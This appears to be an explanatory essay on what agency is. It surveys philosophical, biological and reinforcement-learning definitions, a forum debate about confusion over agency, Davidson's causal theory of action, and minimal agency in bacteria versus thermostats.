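# What agency is, and what partial forms of it look like

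## What people mean by "agent", and why some say we are confused about it

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. For example, a woman acts when she shuts a window because she is cold, but a window does not act when the wind blows it shut. Many things fall somewhere in between. A thermostat also responds to cold, and a bacterium swims towards food, though few people would say that either acts in quite the way the woman does. That leaves the questions of which things act, and what it would be for something to act only partly, with some but not all of what a full agent has.

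Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have all worked on these questions, and they have attached the word "agent" to different things.

### Five uses of the word

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change in something else, as when chemists speak of oxidising agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", since it occurs wherever one thing causes another. Even the wind counts as an agent, so this sense doesn't distinguish people from inanimate things.

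Philosophers usually use "agent" much more narrowly, to mean a being that does things intentionally. Roughly, it acts for reasons, and its beliefs and desires explain what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Aristotle and Hume, and its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

In a third use, from biology, an agent is an organism that keeps itself going through its interactions with its surroundings, so that some outcomes are good or bad for it. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran defended this view at a symposium in Montreal in May 2026 (summarised in Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). Some biologists dislike the word "agent". The John Templeton Foundation (2023), a research funder, describes a common suspicion that talk of goals and purposes brings in vitalism (the old idea that a special essence sets living things apart) or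 even intelligent design. On the traditional view, Darwinian theory does not need the concept of agency.

A fourth use comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent is the part of the set-up that selects actions, and everything else is the environment. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The goal is for the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. "Agent" here names a role that even a ten-line program can fill.

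In the newest use, common in product announcements, an agent is a language model that can use tools. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a bare model, which maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards, with the same kind of model inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting that builds up memory as it runs. His slogan is "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He thinks these systems are new in that nobody writes their course of action in advance. An automated trading system may run for months without supervision, but it carries out strategies that analysts defined beforehand. A language model agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps while it runs.

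People use the word "agent" differently even when they agree on the wording of a definition. At the Montreal symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, proposed three criteria for agency: a boundary between the system and its environment, an ability to influence that environment, and behaviour directed at outcomes that matter to the system itself. Barandiaran's three conditions were nearly the same. Yet by Facal's account, Bergerot found rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning, while Barandiaran concluded that present AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the last criterion. Bergerot's conclusion follows if a reward written by a designer can count as something that matters to the system, even in a limited way. Barandiaran requires active self-maintenance, which no reward function provides.

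Timaite and Castelle make a more radical complaint in *Agents without Agency*. They draw on anthropology and sociology to contest an assumption they find throughout AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual system. If they are right, we cannot settle whether a system is an agent by examining only that system.

### Seven test cases

Definitions of agency are easy to nod along to until someone applies them. Seven examples will serve for that.

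- A thermostat closes a switch when the room is colder than its setting and opens the switch when the room is warm enough. It has one sensor, one output, and a setting that somebody else chose.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards sugar by alternating straight runs with random tumbles. It compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago and tumbles less often while things are improving. It has no nervous system and no map of where the sugar is.
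- A digger wasp brings paralysed prey to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags it inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the prey a short way off during the inspection, and the wasp fetched it back and inspected again. He could make her repeat this dozens of times, though wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three rounds.
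- A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best score. It beats every human being at this. It can do nothing else, and nothing outside the board figures in its calculations.
- A language model answering one question takes in text and produces text. Then it stops, and nothing carries over.
- The same model run as an agent sits inside software that calls it again and again, carries out the commands it writes (run this program, send that email), and feeds the results back to it until the task is done. The model's internal parameters are identical to those in the previous case.
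- A company signs contracts, owns property and outlives its staff. It may pursue profit for a century, although everything it does is done by some person or machine on its behalf.

All seven count as agents under the causal use. The bacterium and the wasp count under Barandiaran's use, but neither version of the language model does. Only the model with tools counts under the product use. Philosophers disagree about whether the wasp has beliefs and desires, and about whether a company does.

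### Is anybody confused?

Some people respond to all this by saying that "we are confused about agency". The phrase is common in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. People in the field usually give this confusion as a reason to delay AI development until the mathematics is further along.

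On 17 February 2026, Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo who works in this field, published a critical post on the forum LessWrong with the refrain as its title, *We are confused about agency*. The post drew long replies. Its two most substantial critics were Richard Ngo, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly at MIRI.

Much of the argument concerns one theory, expected-utility maximisation. It holds that a rational agent prefers the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, then adding up the results: EU(A) = Σ p(o | A) · u(o). A one-in-ten chance of something worth 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so it beats a certain 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories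 of Rational Choice* notes that the theory can be read in two ways. Utilities and probabilities may determine what the agent should prefer, or the preferences may come first and the numbers may simply be a way of representing them. On the second reading, the agent doesn't need to have utilities stored anywhere inside it.

The theory fits an ideal agent with unlimited time to calculate. Real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited time, memory and information. A chess program that applied the rule literally would have to follow every line of play to the end of the game. No computer can do that, so programs stop searching early and estimate how good the position is.

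Wyeth first objects to the word "confused" because it is stronger than "uncertain" or "ignorant". It suggests that people lack even the right concepts to start with, and he reads John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, as arguing roughly that. Wyeth thinks this overlooks a large literature. Statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agents, and they share tools such as probability. He admits that it is very hard for one person to learn enough of each field to see the connections, and that he hasn't done so himself. Still, he thinks existing knowledge is very likely enough to spell out most of the necessary concepts, and he puts the probability that "confused" is simply the wrong description at about 65%.

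Wyeth compares agency to life. Biology has unifying principles such as evolution, widely shared machinery such as DNA, and hard limits from thermodynamics. Within those limits, a great many kinds of organism work by different mechanisms, some of them poorly understood. Nobody concludes from this that biologists are confused about life, and he thinks agency is a similarly intricate subject.

Benson-Tilsen accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature with many shared ideas, but they lacked the most important concept. Someone writing after Linnaeus gave biology its system of classification could have announced that the conceptual scheme was now in place. They would have been right about the advance but would have failed to imagine the next one. Benson-Tilsen added that even a biologist in 1900 knew nothing of the networks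 by which genes switch one another on and off.

Wyeth answered that biology before Lamarck seems to have lacked unifying principles for its central questions, so Benson-Tilsen's description might fit only the period between Lamarck, who had a partly correct account of how species adapt, and Darwin. He called the two men contemporaries and concluded that this period was rather short. But Lamarck published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born and fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*, which weakens that reply. Wyeth's other reply is stronger. He suspects that the present understanding of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he says he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure. Benson-Tilsen's argument also has a weakness, because he guesses that biologists in 2026 are still confused in the relevant sense. If they are, nearly every science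 may be confused, and confusion alone can't show that anyone should wait before building something.

Ngo objected on different grounds. He denied that the claim was ever about missing concepts. He thinks the reigning theory, expected-utility maximisation, has enough anomalies and limitations to suggest that a much better one could be found. Similarly, if physicists before Einstein had said they were confused about space and time, a sensible colleague would have been wrong to tell them to stick to confusions that affected practical problems, even though plenty of equations already used those notions to make accurate predictions.

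Wyeth replied that the analogy was tortured. He argued that Einstein started from a specific problem, which was that the speed of light is the same for observers in relative motion. He added that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, which is unusual outside physics, and that making AI safe is an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity. Another commenter extended the moon landing comparison, saying that AI safety research is at about the stage of Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket equation. Wyeth's first point seems the strongest, because Ngo's comments mention anomalies but don't identify one that could play the role the speed of light played for Einstein.

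The commenter who brought up rockets also argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are relaxed, much as relativity turns into Newton's physics at low speeds. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but pointed out that this is no reason to think a clean theory exists. Wyeth and Ngo probably disagree mainly about whether one does, and neither has a proof. Wyeth expects different models for different aspects of bounded agency, with some general principles but no grand unification. Ngo expects a unified theory, and conceded in the thread that his argument relies on there being one. Benson-Tilsen's comparison with a laptop's operating system weakens one argument for Wyeth's side, because it shows that intricate things can still have a theory. An operating system is unavoidably complicated because it has to deal with a keyboard,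 a screen and a network, yet people can understand it because it follows a few principles throughout.

The two sides disagree less on the practical question than the slogan suggests. Wyeth hopes for an account that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar, and both accept that such an account would not be enough to make an advanced AI system safe. Wyeth grants that people are confused about AI alignment (getting such systems to do what their makers intend) and about parts of it, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He wants researchers to work on those parts directly. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they can, because a mind that can modify itself may discard any feature researchers have studied in isolation, and only a general understanding of minds would show which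 features last.

One commenter said that being confused about agency means being unable to design an agent with known, measurable properties, the way a nuclear engineer can design a power station and predict its output and likely failures. Another traced the confusion to the idea of a separate thing that acts, arguing that the line between an agent and its surroundings exists only in the observer's description. Someone replied that this proves too much, because far more information flows within one brain than between two people exchanging comments, however an observer describes them.

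One commenter posted a list of about twenty candidates and asked which were agents. The person who replied described agents as "an empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan to hit narrow targets, with no sharp boundary. They counted a nematode worm, a dog, Amazon and a language model (with or without agent software around it) as agents. They called the thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent", and said evolution by natural selection was not one. These verdicts are reasonable, but they are one person's, and Barandiaran would reject several of them.

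Biologists can work without a settled definition of life, but AI forecasters have less room to leave "agent" undefined. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) reviews the argument that agentic AI would seek power by default, and leaves open, among other questions, whether advanced AI will be agentic at all. Companies already sell agentic AI in the product sense, but none exists in Barandiaran's sense, so nobody can check a forecast of "agentic AI" until the forecaster says which sense is meant.

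## Agency as intentional action

Philosophers who use "agent" in the narrow sense usually start by saying what makes an event an action, then define an agent as anything with the capacity to perform one. The resulting theory fits adult human beings well but animals and machines less well, and it has difficulty even with people who act half-heartedly.

### One event, several descriptions

Suppose you come home, flick a switch and turn on the light, and the light alerts a burglar. You meant to turn on the light but not to alert the burglar, since you didn't know he was there. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that alerting him was still something you did. In their view there was only one event, which can be described as flicking the switch, turning on the light or alerting the burglar. They counted an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Alvin Goldman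 instead counted several actions, with the flick of the switch generating the rest, but he too traced every unintentional action back to an intentional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this shared view the standard conception of action.

Many bodily events fail the test. The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who bumps into the person behind him. He acted if he was jumping back from a car, because he meant to jump. But if a dizzy spell caused the bump, he didn't mean to do anything under any description, and the bump just happened to him.

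That leaves the question of what makes an event intentional. Anscombe's test was whether the agent could answer the question "Why?" from his own point of view, even if he hadn't rehearsed the answer. Davidson looked for a desire for some end and a belief that the action would serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

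Davidson's most influential claim was that the desire and belief for which someone acts also cause the action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus for a haircut, but he also likes cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would make the trip sensible too, but they aren't why he goes. Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference, since the desire and belief about the haircut caused the trip and the ones about soda didn't. A. I. Melden had argued that reasons can't be causes, because a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and signaling a turn intentionally logically requires intending to signal a turn. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. For example, a sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, but that doesn't stop the sun from being its cause.

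This reply defeats Melden's argument, though it doesn't prove that reasons are causes. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon (2016) offer a way to tell Larry's reasons apart without appealing to causes. Their proposal, applied to his case, is that he would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair. A causal theorist will want to know what makes those conditionals true.

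Most philosophers took Davidson's side, but they have since added intention as a third mental state, alongside belief and desire. Michael Bratman pointed out in 1987 that a person can want clean teeth and believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet stay at home because she doesn't intend to go. Davidson himself came to accept that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires. In the usual modern version, a belief and a desire cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement.

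### Causes that go astray

Davidson's example of a climber shows that the causal theory needs another condition. The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be rid of both by loosening his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally, or perform any action at all.

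In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man did act, since he fired the gun, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser suggest that an agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if it happens roughly as the agent planned, and this man did not plan to cause a stampede. The climber's case is harder because the causal chain goes wrong before he has done anything.

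So the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", and that phrase needs to be defined. Adding intentions isn't enough, because forming the intention to let go could be what unnerves the climber. Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing like nervousness in between. But nerve signals, at least, always come between an intention and a hand movement, so the proposal needs a rule for telling harmless intermediaries from harmful ones.

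Other philosophers look at how the movement responds to circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his hand further if the rope is sticky, and will stop if he notices that a safety latch still ties him to the other man. The nervous climber's hand would not adjust in either case. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that theorists should look at whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, not at what came before it.

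Guidance seems to be the right place to look, but appealing to it doesn't complete the definition. The causal theorist wanted to explain an agent's control over his movements using only mental events and their effects. "Guidance" is nearly a synonym for control, so leaving it unexplained gives up that project. Explaining it as feedback raises the question of which feedback counts, since a thermostat has feedback too. In 1974 Davidson doubted that anyone would complete the definition, and he thought the theory was best understood as giving only necessary conditions for agency. Goldman thought it was up to scientists to find the missing part. Philosophers were still proposing solutions in 2016.

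The climber example also shows why it is hard to recognise agents by watching them. His hand opens just as it might have if he had meant to open it, so an observer can't tell from that single movement whether it was an action. The observer would need to know how the movement came about, or at least what the hand would have done if the rope had been different.

### Whether animals act

If agency is the capacity for intentional action, the theory has a consequence that many people find hard to accept:

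1. An agent is a being capable of intentional action.
2. Intentional action requires beliefs and desires with content, meaning states that represent how things are or how the creature wants them to be.
3. Many animals have no such states.
4. So many animals are not agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a spider does something when it crosses its web must either reject a premise or credit the spider with beliefs and desires.

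Davidson accepted that his account of agency excludes animals. He argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. His reasoning, roughly, was that having a belief requires grasping that one could be mistaken, and that only speakers have the concept of a mistake. This also excludes human infants. Opponents usually reject the first premise, because a child seems able to believe that her toy is under the blanket well before she has any idea of what a belief is. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff set a lower standard, allowing us to credit an animal with beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does.

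Experiments with rats show what such an explanation might rest on. In 1985, Anthony Dickinson reported on rats that had learned to press a lever for food, which experimenters then made worthless to them, for instance by letting them eat their fill. Some rats stopped pressing. Their behaviour seems to have depended on both what the lever produced and whether they currently wanted it, which resembles at least a simple belief and desire. Rats with much more training kept pressing. The sight of the lever seems to have triggered their movement whether or not they wanted the food. A follower of Davidson can reply that an association between pressing and food is still not a belief, but must then explain what it lacks apart from words.

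Kim Sterelny, by contrast, argues that behavior explained by desires can sometimes be explained equally well by drives, which are more basic mechanisms that represent nothing. The digger wasp that keeps dragging back her prey is probably such a case. Someone could say that she wants to provision her nest, but a chain of triggered routines would explain her repetitions at least as well. Under the standard theory, a creature must also be able to combine the contents of its mental states as premises in practical reasoning, beyond merely having the right states, and it is hard to show that a wasp does so.

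Frankfurt argued against the claim that action needs such states. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of university lecture notes, reconstructs his argument. A spider is acting when it scuttles over its web, but not when somebody picks it up and carries it across. We draw the same contrast between what people do and what happens to them. But spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in their case. If the contrast is the same for people, intention can't explain it in our case either.

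The lecturer thinks the weakest step is the claim that the two contrasts are the same, since they may only resemble each other. The claim about spiders' minds has also become less safe. The notes for *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* keep an earlier remark that no amount of research would make a convincing case for intentions in spiders, but they add "oops" after it and refer students to a scientific review of spider cognition.

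Frankfurt defined action as "behaviour whose course is under the guidance of an agent". One advantage of this definition is that an agent can guide something without starting it. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), observes that people often act by letting things run, as when someone coasts downhill while watching the road, ready to correct her course. But it is hard to say when the guidance is the agent's. A web's structure also guides the spider's legs, and if somebody straps you to a motorised exercise bike, the pedals guide your legs. Frankfurt needs guidance that belongs to the agent, and he can't define an agent as whatever provides that guidance, because the definition would be circular.

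People also do many things, such as changing gear or improvising in a jazz band, without obviously consulting beliefs and desires. Some philosophers conclude that much human action involves no mental representation, and a few conclude that none of it does. Defenders of the standard theory answer that a representation needn't be conscious, and that a driver's automatic movements serve a purpose she does represent, such as getting home. This answer works less well for a zebra grazing than for long-term plans, where it works best, because it is hard to see how anybody could save for retirement without representing it. For cases like the zebra, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions an intermediate possibility, that some goals take the form of maps or motor patterns rather than anything like a sentence.

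A more modest defence gives up the claim that all agency is the capacity for intentional action. The theory then describes one important kind of agency, and there may be more basic kinds, including the "minimal agency" that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues find in bacteria. This seems the most sensible response, and it allows the spider to count as an agent. But the theory no longer explains what all agents have in common. John Hyman's rival theory, which *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses, explains this by defining an action as the causing of a change by a substance. That definition is close to the broad sense of "agent" in which chemicals qualify, so Hyman has to distinguish human action separately, as the product of cognitive and motor systems working together.

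O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, tries to find where intentional agency begins. She imagines a bee that registers nectar and flies towards it, and keeps trying even when a barrier is plainly in the way. She suggests that the bee would need to revise its information in light of new evidence to count as an intentional agent. It would also need something like a desire, which it could hold back when the goal was out of reach, and some independence from the desires nature gave it. She contrasts the bee with a cat that is stalking a pigeon, sees a large dog, and retreats to wait in the sun. The cat doesn't weigh options or think of the dog as a reason, as a child might when her friend objects to her taking an apple. O'Brien would still put the cat and the child in the same category, and tentatively suggests that this is because both have a point of view from which things look delicious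 or frightening. Requiring such a point of view would exclude any machine that feels nothing.

### When the agent only half takes part

Other critics think the standard theory requires too little. In 1971 Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in caring about what moves them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it, which is a second-order desire, or a desire about a desire. People identify with the desires they want to be moved by, and this smoker doesn't identify with his craving. Yet he fully satisfies Davidson's theory when he lights up. He wants nicotine, he believes the cigarette will supply it, and this desire and belief together cause him to strike the match.

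David Velleman argued in 1992 that this exposes a general flaw. It always seems possible for a person to disown the desire that moves him, so a desire and a belief that cause a movement don't "add up to the agent's being involved". Second-order desires don't obviously help, because he might disown those as well. Velleman didn't want to bring in the agent as a cause in addition to mental events, so he looked for a mental state that nobody can disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who asks whether to go along with that desire is already looking for reasons, and so is already acting on it.

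Bratman agreed that the theory leaves out self-government, but he thought planning could account for it. A hot-tempered manager, for example, might adopt a policy of never counting her wish for revenge as a reason when she deals with staff. Although she can still reconsider the policy, it connects what she does this year with what she did last year, and it settles which of her desires she treats as reasons when she deliberates. Bratman thinks that policies of this sort represent the person's own standpoint because they help to unify her as an agent over time.

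Mele replied in 2003 that the agent hadn't disappeared. He argued that a desire can't be the agent, even functionally, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also argued that a smoker who lights up against his better judgement still takes part in the action, though in a defective way, and suggested that "shrinking agent" would be a better name for the problem than "disappearing agent". He added that Davidson's theory was meant to explain intentional action in general, so its failure to explain self-control or wholeheartedness is no objection to it. Mele seems right that the smoker takes part, since he bought the cigarettes, found the matches and could explain every step.

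Mele's answer yields a usable notion of partial agency, in which a being acts intentionally but lacks something further, such as awareness of its motives, responsiveness to reasons, self-control or the ability to govern itself by policies. It may lack one of these and have the others. O'Brien's cat, as she describes it, has no capacity to assess its own motives, whereas the smoker has that capacity but on this occasion it fails to govern what he does. Anyone who calls either of them "partly an agent" should specify whether the capacity is missing or is present but fails to govern the action.

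A simpler agent may not be a human agent with some parts removed. Ferrero distinguishes an additive picture, in which reasoning and planning are added to animal capacities without changing them, from a transformative one, in which they change how all those capacities work. Human hunger, for example, may be a different kind of thing from a cat's, because a person can diet or fast. If the transformative picture is correct, we can't learn what a cat's agency is like by subtracting reasoning and planning from our own.

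### Beliefs and desires in machines

On the standard theory, whether an AI system is an agent depends on whether it has the right mental states, such as beliefs and desires. Realists hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it contains the right internal states with the right content, and they find it far from obvious that any AI system does. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, so they see no obvious obstacle to counting AI systems as intentional agents.

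Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), separates the question of which of a system's movements or outputs are actions from the question of whether it can act at all. Philosophers can usually treat the two as one when they discuss people, but for AI the second has to come first. He thinks we can't answer it from behaviour alone, because people readily see agency even in triangles moving about on a screen, or from internal structure alone, because we may rule out anything that isn't built like us.

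Wong's example is ChatGPT. In experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2024), people who had talked with GPT-4 judged it to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. Wong notes that many researchers still doubted that such systems act or understand, partly because the systems did badly on tests of abstract reasoning such as François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Later models do far better on the original puzzles, so this reason is now weaker. Wong's other explanation, which doesn't depend on test scores, is that researchers know how companies train these models but not how the training produces their abilities. He thinks we would stop calling a well-behaved system an agent if we found nothing suitable inside it.

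Training offers realists one piece of evidence. Drawing on work by Patrick Butlin (2024), Wong points out that reinforcement learning makes a system's outputs sensitive to how well they obtain reward, which looks like having goals in some sense. The argument has some force, but past reward also shaped the rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. To show that a trained model acts on something like a desire, a researcher would need evidence that its outputs depend on its current goals, and not only on what earned reward in the past.

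The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises a different doubt, that designers impose an AI system's goals from outside. This can't be decisive by itself, because evolution imposed the cat's goals. O'Brien instead requires some independence from given desires, and she shows that not every kind of independence is enough. She imagines a computer that suppresses a built-in desire 80% of the time and acts on it the other 20%. Its designer no longer determines what it does on a given occasion, but it isn't clear that the computer controls the outcome either.

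Oddly, the theory also implies that if beliefs and desires have to be somewhere in a language model, running it in a loop with tools doesn't create them. The parameters are the same as when the model answers a single question. The loop can supply something closer to Bratman's concern, a plan that the model writes down at the start and that still constrains what it does forty steps later. Realists and instrumentalists are likely to disagree again about whether a text file can serve as an intention.

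In the summary of *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie complains that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. The arguments about animals support her complaint. Davidson, Sterelny and O'Brien all provide ways to show that a creature lacks some ingredient of human action. Applied to a bacterium, these arguments produce a list of missing capacities that doesn't distinguish it from a stone.

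## Minimal agency in simple organisms

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) started from definitions of agency in robotics, AI and theoretical biology rather than from human action. The common core of these definitions was roughly a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They then asked what would make each part of that description true of a system regardless of who is watching it. They call the result minimal agency, and it requires no beliefs, desires or other mental representations.

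### Three conditions

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a tank doesn't do this, since its only boundary is the tank. An observer can draw a boundary around anything. For example, someone may call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but they are one thing only because she finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't get its identity from an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to give her an identity, and so on without end. This argument shows that some individuals must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, because the regress stops at the first observer who does.

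*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Asking who supplies the energy won't capture this, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence don't capture it either. A woman diving into the sea and a man falling off the cliff beside her move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. The authors settle on something weaker than causing the movement, which they call modulation. The system changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. Slightly simplified, their equations are:

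dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since how each changes depends on both. The asymmetry comes from p, the conditions in Q that the system can change and the environment typically doesn't. For the diver, p includes her contact with the ledge, which she changes by jumping.

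*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm, which it can fail to meet. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravitation. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and is the source of her tremors, but she doesn't regulate them according to a norm, so they aren't actions. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the norm must come from the system itself. In living things, they trace it to precariousness. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone thinks.

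Put together, a system is an agent for a particular kind of interaction with its environment if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated.
2. The network needs certain conditions in order to continue, and these depend on the environment.
3. The system alters the terms of the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

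The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, so a creature can be an agent in some interactions and not in others. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by its own norms, but the kitten isn't acting because the mother does the regulating. A cell isn't acting when passive osmosis happens to restore its balance with its surroundings.

### A bacterium and a thermostat

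*E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long helical filaments with motors at their base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell can't steer, so it can influence where it goes only by changing when it tumbles.

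The cell compares present with past sugar levels chemically. When receptors on its surface detect more sugar, they quickly suppress a chemical signal that makes the motors switch to clockwise. Over the next few seconds, enzymes modify the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The receptors' binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while their modification reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. If the cell is swimming towards sugar, binding increases faster than the modification can compensate, so the signal stays low and the run lasts longer. If it is swimming away, it soon tumbles. Over many runs the cell drifts towards the sugar. The cell detects only a quantity that rises and falls, and Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it doesn't register that it has moved.

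The bacterium clearly meets the individuality condition, because its metabolism makes its proteins and membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. It also seems to meet the asymmetry condition, with its motors' direction of rotation as the parameter p. But the paper acknowledges that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a parameter that the system modulates or as another variable, which supports the view that all these conditions depend on the observer.

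The normativity of *E. coli*'s behaviour is more doubtful than the textbook example suggests. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolise, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. In these cases the mechanism runs the same way whether or not the chemical benefits the cell. The bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues list as an agent performs "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis", meaning that its metabolic state affects how it swims. They also say that a subsystem following a fixed norm, regardless of the rest of the agent's state, acts as an external constraint on the agent, and they leave the status of reflexes open. A strict reading of their account may therefore exclude much of what *E. coli* does. On a more generous reading, it is enough that swimming towards sugar usually helps keep the cell alive.

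Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations that mention goals can be useful even to someone who knows the chemistry. These explanations can be shorter and easier to compute with than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something might function, but they may leave things out.

A thermostat isn't an agent even on the generous reading. It changes how the heater and the room affect each other, so it has some claim to asymmetry. But its parts don't sustain one another. If removed, its temperature-sensitive strip would keep bending for decades. A person chooses its setting, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. Barandiaran and colleagues say a system that satisfies only norms imposed from outside should not count as a model of agency. If frost would crack the thermostat's casing, heating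 the room would help preserve the device, but it still wouldn't be an agent, because it isn't a network of processes that run down without each other.

### Functions and indicators

Burge's *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) also extends agency to single-celled organisms without attributing mental representations to them. On this account, which Pollon explains in detail in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, acts when it swims or eats, because these are coordinated behaviours of the whole organism that come from its "central behavioral capacities". Shivering, coughing and a deer's freezing in the headlights are passive behaviours, because peripheral systems produce them. The movement of proteins across the paramecium's membrane isn't behaviour at all. Michael Tomasello sets a much higher threshold for agency, beginning his evolutionary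 stages with vertebrates.

The norms in Burge's account come from biological function, which he ties to surviving long enough to mate. This handles some cases better than self-maintenance does, such as the Pacific salmon that stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. The journey has an obvious function, but it does not help the salmon maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues would have to find some other self-sustaining organisation that the journey maintains, perhaps in the fish's patterns of behaviour.

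Pollon objects that Burge never says what "central" means in a creature without a nervous system. The nucleus is the obvious candidate, but it regulates nearly everything in the cell, so all of a paramecium's behaviour would count as action. If Burge falls back on his list of examples, no biological finding could count against him, and Pollon concludes that the account is trivial. That seems too harsh, since Burge explicitly says the account is not a definition, but he does leave "central" unexplained for these creatures. Barandiaran and colleagues face a similar problem. They require the agent as a whole to do the regulating, but *E. coli*'s swimming mechanism looks about as peripheral as a cough. Pollon proposes instead that basic agency consists in moving towards the best overall place available, given several, often competing, features of the environment. This at least involves trading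 off needs, which a single reflex does not do.

Fred Dretske proposed a different test in 1988. Many things indicate something, as a tree's rings indicate its age, but Dretske required an internal state to cause a movement *because of* what it indicates. The strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature and operates the switch, but it has that job because an engineer knew what it indicates. Natural selection gave the bacterium its wiring, but Dretske thought this explains only why bacteria with such wiring exist, not why a particular bacterium has it. He therefore turned to learning. When a rat learns to press a lever at the sound of a tone, a connection forms in that rat between an internal state and the movement because of what the state indicates.

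Dretske's test nearly reverses the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues. A program that learns by trial and error seems to do better on it than a bacterium, because the program's own training strengthens connections that carry useful information.

### What the digger wasp actually does

Burge says that examples drive his account, and Barandiaran and colleagues also argue from cases. Arguing from cases works only if people describe them correctly, and they described the digger wasp incorrectly.

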